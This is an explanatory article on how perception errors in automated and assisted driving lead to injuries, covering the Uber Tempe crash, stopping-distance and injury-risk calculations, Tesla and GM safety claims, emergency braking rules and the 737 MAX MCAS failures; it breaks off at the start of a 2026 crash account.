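Other errors develop over time. The software may label an object a bicycle in one frame and a vehicle in the next, or lose track of it when something passes in front. Either error can make the software treat a previously detected object as a new one. Unstable labels and lost tracking history both contributed to the Tempe crash.

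### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 71 km/h. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The car had cameras, radars and a lidar. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the system recorded:

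| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
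| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which would have stopped the car in about 30 metres. The sensors had therefore detected her in ample time for the car to stop.

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known speed or direction, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification lasted until the next reading, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, as it did for any vehicle or bicycle in a lane, but she was walking across the lanes. Its predictions therefore switched between her standing still and her moving alongside the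 car, and in neither case did it predict a collision.

The software also lost information when it switched between sensors. At 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explained that the system was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

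At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. It then took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator during that second.

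When the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h and killed her. Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact could have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

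The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

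The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its records show no interaction at the time.

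The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or to make the crash less severe. In a police test on the same road, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. In the car's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash seem almost unavoidable, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much brighter than the recording.

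The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, but the NTSB said only that it may have affected her judgement. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

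Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### A factory robot and a surgical navigation system

In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea grabbed a robotics company's employee who had been checking its sensors and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He died of his injuries. The first news reports, citing police, said the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers. But a police official then told the Associated Press that the machine was too simple to confuse a person with a box. Security footage suggested that the man had walked up to the robot carrying a box, which probably triggered it.

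The robot was involved in the man's death, but it has not been established that it misidentified him as a box. If the police official was right, the sensor may have correctly detected the box the man was holding, and the robot had no effective way of detecting the man.

The evidence from surgery is weaker. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that US regulators had since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, compared with eight before the change. At least ten patients were reportedly injured. Most reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place.

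Two patients who had strokes after surgeons damaged an artery are suing, alleging that the software contributed. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the device caused any injury. The regulators' reports are unconfirmed and are not meant to establish causes. The rise in their number cannot show that machine learning made the device less safe without data on how many operations used it before and after the change.

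## How a missed or late detection becomes an injury

Uber's test car in Tempe had ample room to stop, but its software began to slow the car only when almost none of that room was left. The harm from such a delay depends on the car's speed, the distance left for braking, and who or what the car hits.

### Stopping distance

A car's stopping distance has two parts. Until the brakes act, the car keeps its original speed *v* and covers a distance of *vt*, where *t* is the delay between the hazard's appearance and the start of braking. The brakes then slow the car at a steady rate *a*. It takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total is:

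*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Perception failures lengthen *t*, whether a driver glances at a phone or software loses track of an object. The braking distance depends on the car's speed, brakes and tyres and on the road, so better perception does not shorten it.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop, whenever braking starts. If braking starts after 1.5 seconds, the car first covers 20.8 metres and stops after a total of 34.6 metres, about 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

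If the delay leaves only *s* metres for braking, and that is too few, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed of:

*u* = √(*v*² − 2*as*)

After a delay of 2.0 seconds, the car has 7.2 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. After 2.5 seconds, it has 0.3 metres left and hits them at almost 50 km/h. The first two delays are realistic for people because they match the average response times that Horrey and Wickens measured after shorter and longer glances away from the road.

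Even a slight delay beyond the limit causes a substantial impact, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. If *t*₀ is the longest delay that still lets the car stop in time, the impact speed after a longer delay *t* is √(2*av*(*t* − *t*₀)), until the delay is so long that the car doesn't brake at all. In the example, *t*₀ is about 1.53 seconds, and a delay of 1.75 seconds leads to an impact at 24 km/h.

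The same lapse can also be harmless. If the pedestrian had stepped out 60 metres ahead, the car could have started braking after 2.5 seconds and still stopped more than 11 metres short of them. The driver might never have learned that anything had gone wrong.

Driving more slowly makes late detections less dangerous. At 40 km/h, the car in the example would stop in time even after a 2-second delay, but after a 2.5-second delay it would hit the pedestrian at 17 km/h. At 60 km/h, it would hit them at 42 km/h after a delay of only 1.5 seconds. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force immediately and that nobody swerves or jumps out of the way.

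### From impact speed to injury

Doctors and crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale to grade injuries as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) or currently untreatable (6). A person's overall grade is that of their worst injury. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives concussion as an example of a moderate injury and a broken bone protruding through the skin as an example of a serious one. The grades are an imperfect guide to lasting harm. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that some leg injuries graded moderate are life-changing and even a minor neck injury can have long-term effects.

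An injury risk curve gives the probability of an injury of at least a certain grade at each speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted such curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, the probability of a serious injury or worse at an impact speed of *u* km/h is about:

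*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.46 − 0.091(*u* − 42.8)))

For death, 3.28 replaces 0.46 and 0.123 replaces 0.091. Applied to the pedestrian 35 metres ahead, the curves give these risks:

| Delay before braking | Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | No impact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.75 seconds | 24 km/h | 29% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 2.0 seconds | 35 km/h | 50% | 23% | 1% |
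| 2.5 seconds | 50 km/h | 78% | 54% | 8% |

One extra second of delay therefore takes the pedestrian from no injury to a more than 50 percent chance of a serious one. Many road-safety researchers call an impact speed safe if the risk of serious injury is no more than 10 percent. In this example, the delay can be no longer than about 1.75 seconds to stay within that limit.

Older people are more easily hurt. In the 50 km/h impact, the formula gives a risk of serious injury of 45 percent for a 30-year-old and 78 percent for an 80-year-old.

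The height of the vehicle's front also affects the risk. At that speed, the risk of serious injury is about 40 percent for a typical car, whose bonnet has a front edge 75 centimetres high, and about 80 percent for a typical pickup, whose edge is at 109 centimetres. At 35 km/h, the risk is 19 percent for the car and 34 percent for the pickup. Monfort and Mueller explain that a high front strikes the torso directly and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. The vehicle's weight makes little difference, because even a small car is far heavier than a person.

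The exact percentages are uncertain. Crash databases overrepresent severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted their data to match national figures, and they left out pedestrians under 16. Their curve reaches a 10 percent risk of death at 50 km/h. An earlier US curve, based on crashes from the 1990s, reaches it at 39 km/h, and in German data the speed is 56 km/h. On the earlier US curve, the pedestrian hit at 50 km/h would have about a one in five chance of dying.

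Other records also show the risk rising steeply with speed. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites 2,127 collisions in which the risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

Braking can save a life even when it starts too late to avoid a collision. Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg at 63 km/h. For an average pedestrian, the estimated risk of death is about 31 percent at that speed and under 1 percent at 30 km/h, which is roughly the speed that immediate full braking could have achieved.

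### People inside vehicles

For people in a vehicle, the best single predictor of injury is how much the collision changes the vehicle's speed. If two vehicles of mass *m*₁ and *m*₂ meet at a closing speed *c* and move on together, the first vehicle's speed changes by:

Δ*v*₁ = *c* × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

A car that hits a stationary car of the same weight at 50 km/h slows by about 25 km/h, and the other car speeds up by the same amount. If the first car hits a stationary lorry ten times its weight, it slows by about 45 km/h. When a car hits a pedestrian, the car hardly slows and the pedestrian's speed changes by roughly the car's full speed, so researchers can use impact speed alone to estimate a pedestrian's risk of injury.

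Occupants also have a seat belt, airbags and a structure that crumples around them. Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, describes an analysis of German crashes that used the same 10 percent threshold for serious injury. The safe speed was 25 km/h where cars could hit pedestrians and 55 km/h where they could collide head-on. Failing to detect a pedestrian is therefore usually more dangerous than failing to detect a car at the same speed.

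The direction of the impact also matters because a car door offers less protection than a bonnet. In a preliminary National Academies statistical model of side crashes, sitting on the side that was hit multiplied the odds of at least a moderate injury by about five, and wearing a seat belt cut those odds by about 90 percent. Each extra metre per second of sideways speed change raised the odds by about 40 percent. TRL's *Equitable Occupant Protection Report* found in British crash data that age raises the risk for belted adults in both frontal and side impacts.

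### Simulating perception errors

The formulas predict the harm from a given delay, but not how often perception errors cause one. Researchers study this by adding errors to simulated driving and counting the collisions.

In the highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, brief losses of detection of the vehicle ahead led to collisions in more than a quarter of runs. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. If a car travelling at 100 km/h had just enough room to stop for a stationary vehicle, braking 0.6 seconds late would mean hitting it at about 55 km/h.

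Other errors had milder effects. When the software overestimated distances by 20 percent, braking started half a second late on average. Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. None of those runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7 percent of them the gap between vehicles then shrank to less than 1.2 seconds, which could lead to a rear-end crash.

These percentages may be unreliable because the results from the runs without added errors are inconsistent. The emergency brakes were set to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. They reportedly acted in 6.1 percent of these runs, yet the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds. The simulation also used simple braking rules and inserted the errors directly into the list of detected objects, and the reported results do not include impact speeds.

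Nascimento and colleagues compared more kinds of error in their simulated intersection, where an automated car had to find a gap in a line of five vehicles that had priority. Without added errors, roughly 1 percent of crossings ended in a collision. The table shows how each error changed the odds of a collision, meaning the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none.

| Error added | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
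|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles seen 5 to 25 degrees out of place | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100 percent | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The effects within each kind of error varied widely around the average. A delay of about 0.3 seconds had no significant effect, while one of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. This would fit the stopping-distance formula if the car usually had a little time to spare. Missing the first vehicle in the line, or detecting a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds by about six. The same errors involving the third vehicle cut the odds by about three quarters, probably because of when that vehicle happened to arrive.

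The ranking also depends on the size and frequency the researchers chose for each error. They varied the chance of an error from 1 to 50 percent, so many runs classed as having a lasting error never had one. At 50 percent, the odds of a collision were 8.5 times the odds without added errors.

The simulation started from the true positions of the vehicles, added ordinary measurement error, and then corrupted the result, without modeling sensors or detection software. It included no pedestrians, and the researchers recorded collisions and distances but not injuries.

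Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, asked where a given chance of missing a hazard does the most harm. Their model treats a journey as random jumps between eight states, defined by whether the car is in an intersection, whether it is going faster than 54 km/h, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They took most of the jump rates from recordings of human drivers. They then gave the car a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard, first in all the states that require braking and then in one at a time.

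Misses during fast driving between intersections led to the most serious accidents, followed by misses during fast driving within them. Exposure probably explains much of the difference. In the recordings, drivers went from fast, steady driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and twice inside them. In slow driving, misses inside intersections did more harm than misses between them.

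Popov and colleagues also report that the time taken to notice an overlooked hazard made little difference. However, their model contains no distances, and they assumed the rate at which accidents follow a late detection. The result therefore cannot show how much half a second matters, and it is not evidence against the stopping-distance formula.

The model treats severity just as simply, counting any accident above 54 km/h as serious and any below it as minor. That threshold is reasonable for collisions between cars, the only kind the model covers. If the model also covered pedestrians, it would count hitting a person at 50 km/h as a minor accident, even though the person would have a more than even chance of serious injury.

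### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to injury risk

Detection scores such as average precision usually weight an error on a parked car across the street the same as an error on a car stopped directly ahead. Kaul and colleagues addressed this by scoring each error by its effect on the car's own driving. Injury risk also depends on how long a miss lasts, how fast the car is going, and how fragile the victim is.

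The number of consecutive misses can matter more than the total. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and two detectors each find a pedestrian in 90 of 100 pictures. The first detector's misses are scattered, so it never loses the pedestrian for more than a tenth of a second. The second misses ten pictures in a row and loses the pedestrian for a full second.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, as before, just as a gap begins. Without the gap, braking would start after 1.5 seconds. With the first detector, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h, with a 4 percent risk of serious injury. With the second, it hits them at almost 50 km/h, and the risk is 54 percent.

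Average response times can mislead in the same way. A system that always starts braking after 1.5 seconds would stop in time. One that takes 1 second half the time and 2 seconds the other half has the same average, but would hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h whenever it took 2 seconds.

A better average score still helps if nothing else changes. When Popov and colleagues reduced the chance of missing a hazard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the probability of an accident also fell about tenfold. But real detectors differ in what they miss as well as how often. The radar detector that Leitgeb and colleagues tested was far better at finding cars than pedestrians, the people most likely to be seriously hurt if a car hits them.

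## The case for using each party as the other's backup

People and machines often miss different things, so each may catch what the other misses. Carmakers already sell two kinds of systems based on this idea: partial automation, which the driver supervises, and automatic emergency braking, which can brake if the driver doesn't.

### A person watching the machine

Makers of partial automation argue that two observers catch more hazards than one does. Suppose a driver misses 1 hazard in 100 and the machine misses 5 in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only 5 times in 10,000.

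Using each party as the other's backup works only if the driver keeps watching. If the car performs so well that the driver's attention drifts, the driver will miss more hazards, and above 20 misses in 100 the pair does worse than the driver would have done alone. The calculation also holds only if fog or glare doesn't make both miss the same hazard, and if a driver who sees the hazard can take over in time.

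The makers also argue that people cope better than software with unfamiliar situations. A driver who has never seen a sofa in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light still knows roughly what to do, but software trained on recordings may not respond correctly.

The fullest statement of this view is Tesla's *Article 39*, which the company prepared to win European approval for FSD. Tesla argues that FSD does not have to drive flawlessly, because its safety comes from software that monitors the road constantly and a driver who can take over. Tesla also argues that supervising leaves drivers less tired, and reports 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on North American highways, compared with 1.34 without it. In Tesla's European test fleet, 92 percent of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, side window or screen before moving into the lane on their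 right, compared with 81 percent of those steering for themselves. However, these test drivers may supervise more carefully than ordinary owners do.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The table compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves, in North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars had emergency braking and other active safety features, so the comparison addresses the relevant question of whether supervised automation adds anything to those features.

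| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, driven by hand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Arterial road | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector road | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local road | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

Across all roads, cars using FSD had 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than cars people drove themselves. Part of that gap arises because people use FSD more on highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile. Highways made up 63 percent of FSD miles and 46 percent of hand-driven miles. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as the hand-driven cars, with its collision rate on each type of road unchanged, the reduction would have been about 48 percent.

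Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust its figures for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the route. When drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, some of the riskiest miles count as miles driven without it. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it, while federal rules require carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off.

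Tesla advertises a weaker comparison, with the average American driver. In early 2026 its website listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features (Teslarati, 2026). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the US average that Tesla used, one per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times as safe.

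Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. A former NHTSA statistician redid an earlier version of the calculation for Reuters, using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's claimed tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Even that figure overstates FSD's advantage, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more safety features.

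Tesla replies that the tow-away count is the closest federal match for its major collisions, and that the comparison within its own fleet is more direct. The second point is right, but the first is hard to accept because the federal data Tesla used also identify airbag crashes.

Ten of the researchers who spoke to Reuters raised a different objection, that Tesla's figures describe a person using FSD rather than FSD alone. That is the right measure for the backup argument, which is about the driver and the system together, but it means the figures don't support letting the driver stop watching. In November 2025, Elon Musk cited the figures when he told shareholders that Tesla was close to allowing drivers to text while FSD was on, which would remove the driver as an observer.

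Some former Tesla employees who labelled training videos told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings. Reuters did not see the videos. If the descriptions are accurate, the drivers worked as a backup in those cases, and FSD alone might have hit someone.

Tesla's newest figures cover 65 million kilometres in five European countries. The company claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving (Thai, 2026). At FSD's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, so it is too early to rely much on the ratio.

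### What insurers and independent researchers find

General Motors makes an even bolder claim for Super Cruise, its hands-free highway system. Anochie (2025), in *GM Reports Strong Adoption and Zero Crashes for Super Cruise*, reported that by October 2025 customers had driven 700 million hands-free miles without a crash attributed to the system. The total has since passed one billion miles. The word "attributed" matters because if Super Cruise misses a stopped car and the driver fails to step in, GM can attribute the crash to the driver, whose job it was to watch.

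The insurer Lemonade charges Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile while FSD, a partial automation system, is driving, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026). An insurer that underestimates risk loses money, so the discount is better evidence of lower risk than an advertisement would be. Still, Lemonade relied on data from Tesla, and a young company may also cut prices to attract customers.

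Researchers without a stake in the systems have found little benefit. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes per mile in 17 US states for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs that only corrected the steering when the car drifted. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or below, where drivers would seldom have used the automation. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference.

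In earlier work that Cicchino reviewed, insurance claims for the same BMWs and Nissans showed no extra benefit from adding lane centring to emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and crash risk did not differ meaningfully between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. The president of IIHS (2024), which published Cicchino's study, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

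These studies cannot rule out a benefit from FSD. They cover much older and simpler systems, and Cicchino knew only which cars had partial automation, not whether it was on when they crashed. If drivers rarely used it, even a large benefit would be hard to detect.

The independent evidence covers older systems, so the evidence about the newest one comes from Tesla, which sells it. The gap within Tesla's fleet is large, and drivers' choices about when to use FSD may not account for all of it, but outsiders cannot check. NHTSA collects crash reports without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators asked the agency to require data on mileage, road type and operating conditions. They also warned that a crash violent enough to destroy a Tesla's transmitter may be missing from the company's statistics.

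### Responsibility without control

Tesla's European submission leaves the driver fully responsible for watching the road and stepping in. Critics object that this blames a person with little real control. The software chooses the speed and when to change lanes, and the driver can only react. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure much as a car's front absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

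The objection is harder to dismiss because Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver for not paying attention. Tesla argues that this would seldom matter, since only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes, of which about 3 million followed a prompt to look at the road. In those cases the driver, who is responsible for checking the lane change, may not have seen it begin.

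Defenders can reply that nobody has to switch FSD on, and that a driver can brake or steer at any moment. They can also argue that a driver and FSD together are worth having if they crash less often than a person alone, and that courts can separately divide the blame more fairly than the manual does. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver after a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, came to $243 million, and the company has appealed.

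That reply works well against the claim that supervision is unfair in itself, but less well against a worry about incentives. A company that expects drivers to take the blame has less reason to fix failures that an attentive driver could have caught, or to make it easier for drivers to stay attentive.

### How emergency braking decides

Emergency braking avoids much of this problem, because the person is still driving and the machine acts only for a second or two. The hard part is deciding when to brake. The software tracks the object ahead, works out the time to collision, and checks whether the driver is already braking or steering. It usually sounds a warning before braking hard.

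Call the probability that the car will crash unless the system brakes p. If the system brakes, there is a probability of 1 − p that it did so needlessly, at a cost of C_false. If it holds back, there is a probability of p that a crash follows, at a cost of C_miss, which is the harm that braking would have prevented. Expected harm is each probability times its cost, so braking is the better choice when:

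p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false. The system should therefore brake once p rises above this threshold:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose designers rate the harm of a needless emergency stop on a quiet street at 1, for the fright and the small chance of being hit from behind, and the harm of failing to brake before a collision at 49. The software should then brake whenever the probability of a crash is above 1/50, or 2 percent. If it estimates the probability at 10 percent, the expected harm is 0.9 from braking and 4.9 from not braking, so it should brake.

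On a crowded motorway, a needless stop could cause a pile-up. If the harm assigned to a needless stop rises to 21, the threshold becomes 21/70, or 30 percent, and at the same 10 percent probability the system should not stop the car. Carmakers may use simpler triggers, such as a fixed time to collision, but any trigger involves the same trade-off, even if its designers never put numbers on it.

### Why high speed is harder

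A driver can avoid a stopped car by braking or by steering around it. A car travelling at speed *v* with a braking deceleration of *a* must start braking *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would hit the obstacle, so the time needed grows with speed. Moving sideways a distance *w* with acceleration *b* takes about √(2*w*/*b*) seconds at any speed. The table assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared and a swerve of 2 metres at 5 metres per second squared.

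| Speed | Latest moment to start braking | Latest moment to start steering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.0 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds before impact |
| 100 km/h | 2.0 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds before impact |
| 145 km/h | 2.9 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds before impact |

At 50 km/h, by the time the car has to brake to avoid a collision, the driver has almost no time left to steer clear, so it is fairly safe to assume that a driver who has done nothing is not going to act. At 100 km/h, a driver who means to change lanes still has a second left to steer when the car has to brake. If the system brakes then, it will sometimes stop a car whose driver was about to steer clear. If it waits until one second before impact, it can only slow the car to about 70 km/h before the collision.

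### What emergency braking prevents

The evidence here is much stronger than for partial automation. Cicchino reviewed earlier studies and found reductions in rear-end crashes of up to 50 percent. University of Michigan researchers working with GM matched the equipment on about 12 million GM vehicles to police crash reports and found 57 percent fewer injury crashes with emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). GM explains that the researchers compared crashes that each feature could affect with crashes it could not, so the 57 percent applies only to the kinds of crash that emergency braking could affect.

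Drivers choose trip by trip whether to use FSD, which is one of the main reasons to doubt Tesla's figures. They don't usually make that choice with emergency braking, so the same doubt doesn't apply to the evidence on it.

Insurance claims show smaller effects, partly because they include many kinds of crash that front braking cannot prevent. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. With front emergency braking alone, claims for damage to other people's property fell by 13 percent and claims for injuries to other people by 9 percent. With the fullest set of features, property claims fell by 39 percent. That set also included rear emergency braking, which prevents many bumps in car parks.

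The remaining claims cost more on average, partly because the systems mostly prevent slower crashes. HLDI, the insurance research group behind the Mazda study, found that cars with more advanced features generally had larger reductions in claims of every size (HLDI, 2025), so newer versions may be getting better at preventing faster crashes.

Pedestrians benefit less from emergency braking. Research that IIHS published in 2022 found that it reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 percent, but found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. The lack of benefit on unlit roads matters because most US pedestrian deaths happen after dark. Cicchino also notes that emergency braking has not handled motorcycles and lorries well.

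### The US standard

Most new cars in the United States have some form of automatic emergency braking. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard for how well it must work. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. It must also detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

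Carmakers sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Their trade association also predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers. A court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the technology had progressed less than expected (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change.

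Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. It found the decision especially odd because the government is also trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The comparison is inexact, because the standard applies to even the cheapest new car, while a driverless taxi can carry several expensive sensors and doesn't have to predict whether a human driver is about to steer. But the group is right that the delay matters, because the standard's toughest requirements cover high speeds and darkness, the conditions in which earlier systems did worst.

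### When the machine acts on a false reading

A machine with more authority can do more harm when it is wrong. In cars, the usual result is phantom braking. NHTSA opened inquiries in 2022 after hundreds of Honda and Tesla drivers complained that their cars had braked hard for no apparent reason.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. They crashed because software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down in response to a sensor that wrongly indicated the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Ethiopian flight, the one it used showed about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15.

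The pilots could counter MCAS only temporarily. When they raised the nose with the switches on their controls, MCAS lowered it again after five seconds. The Indonesian crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. They did not know what was lowering the nose, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut the power to the motor it used, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

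Boeing had badly underestimated C_false, the harm done by a needless action. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, so it would do little harm. If a needless action does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 99, acting on a 1 percent suspicion is reasonable. If a needless action can also destroy the aircraft, both values are 99, and the threshold for acting rises to 50 percent. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that the evidence fell far short of that threshold.

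Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the sensors and switch off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and weakly enough that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

Emergency braking in cars mostly has such limits already. It acts briefly, it can only slow the car, and in many cars the driver can cancel it by steering or pressing the accelerator hard. A false activation can still cause a crash, but it does not keep returning while the driver fights it. The 737 MAX is therefore a strong argument against machines that rely on a single sensor and keep acting after the person corrects them, but a weaker argument against emergency braking. Guarding too heavily against false alarms is also dangerous, as Uber's one-second braking delay showed in Tempe.

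### Who should have the last word

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car continued straight at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

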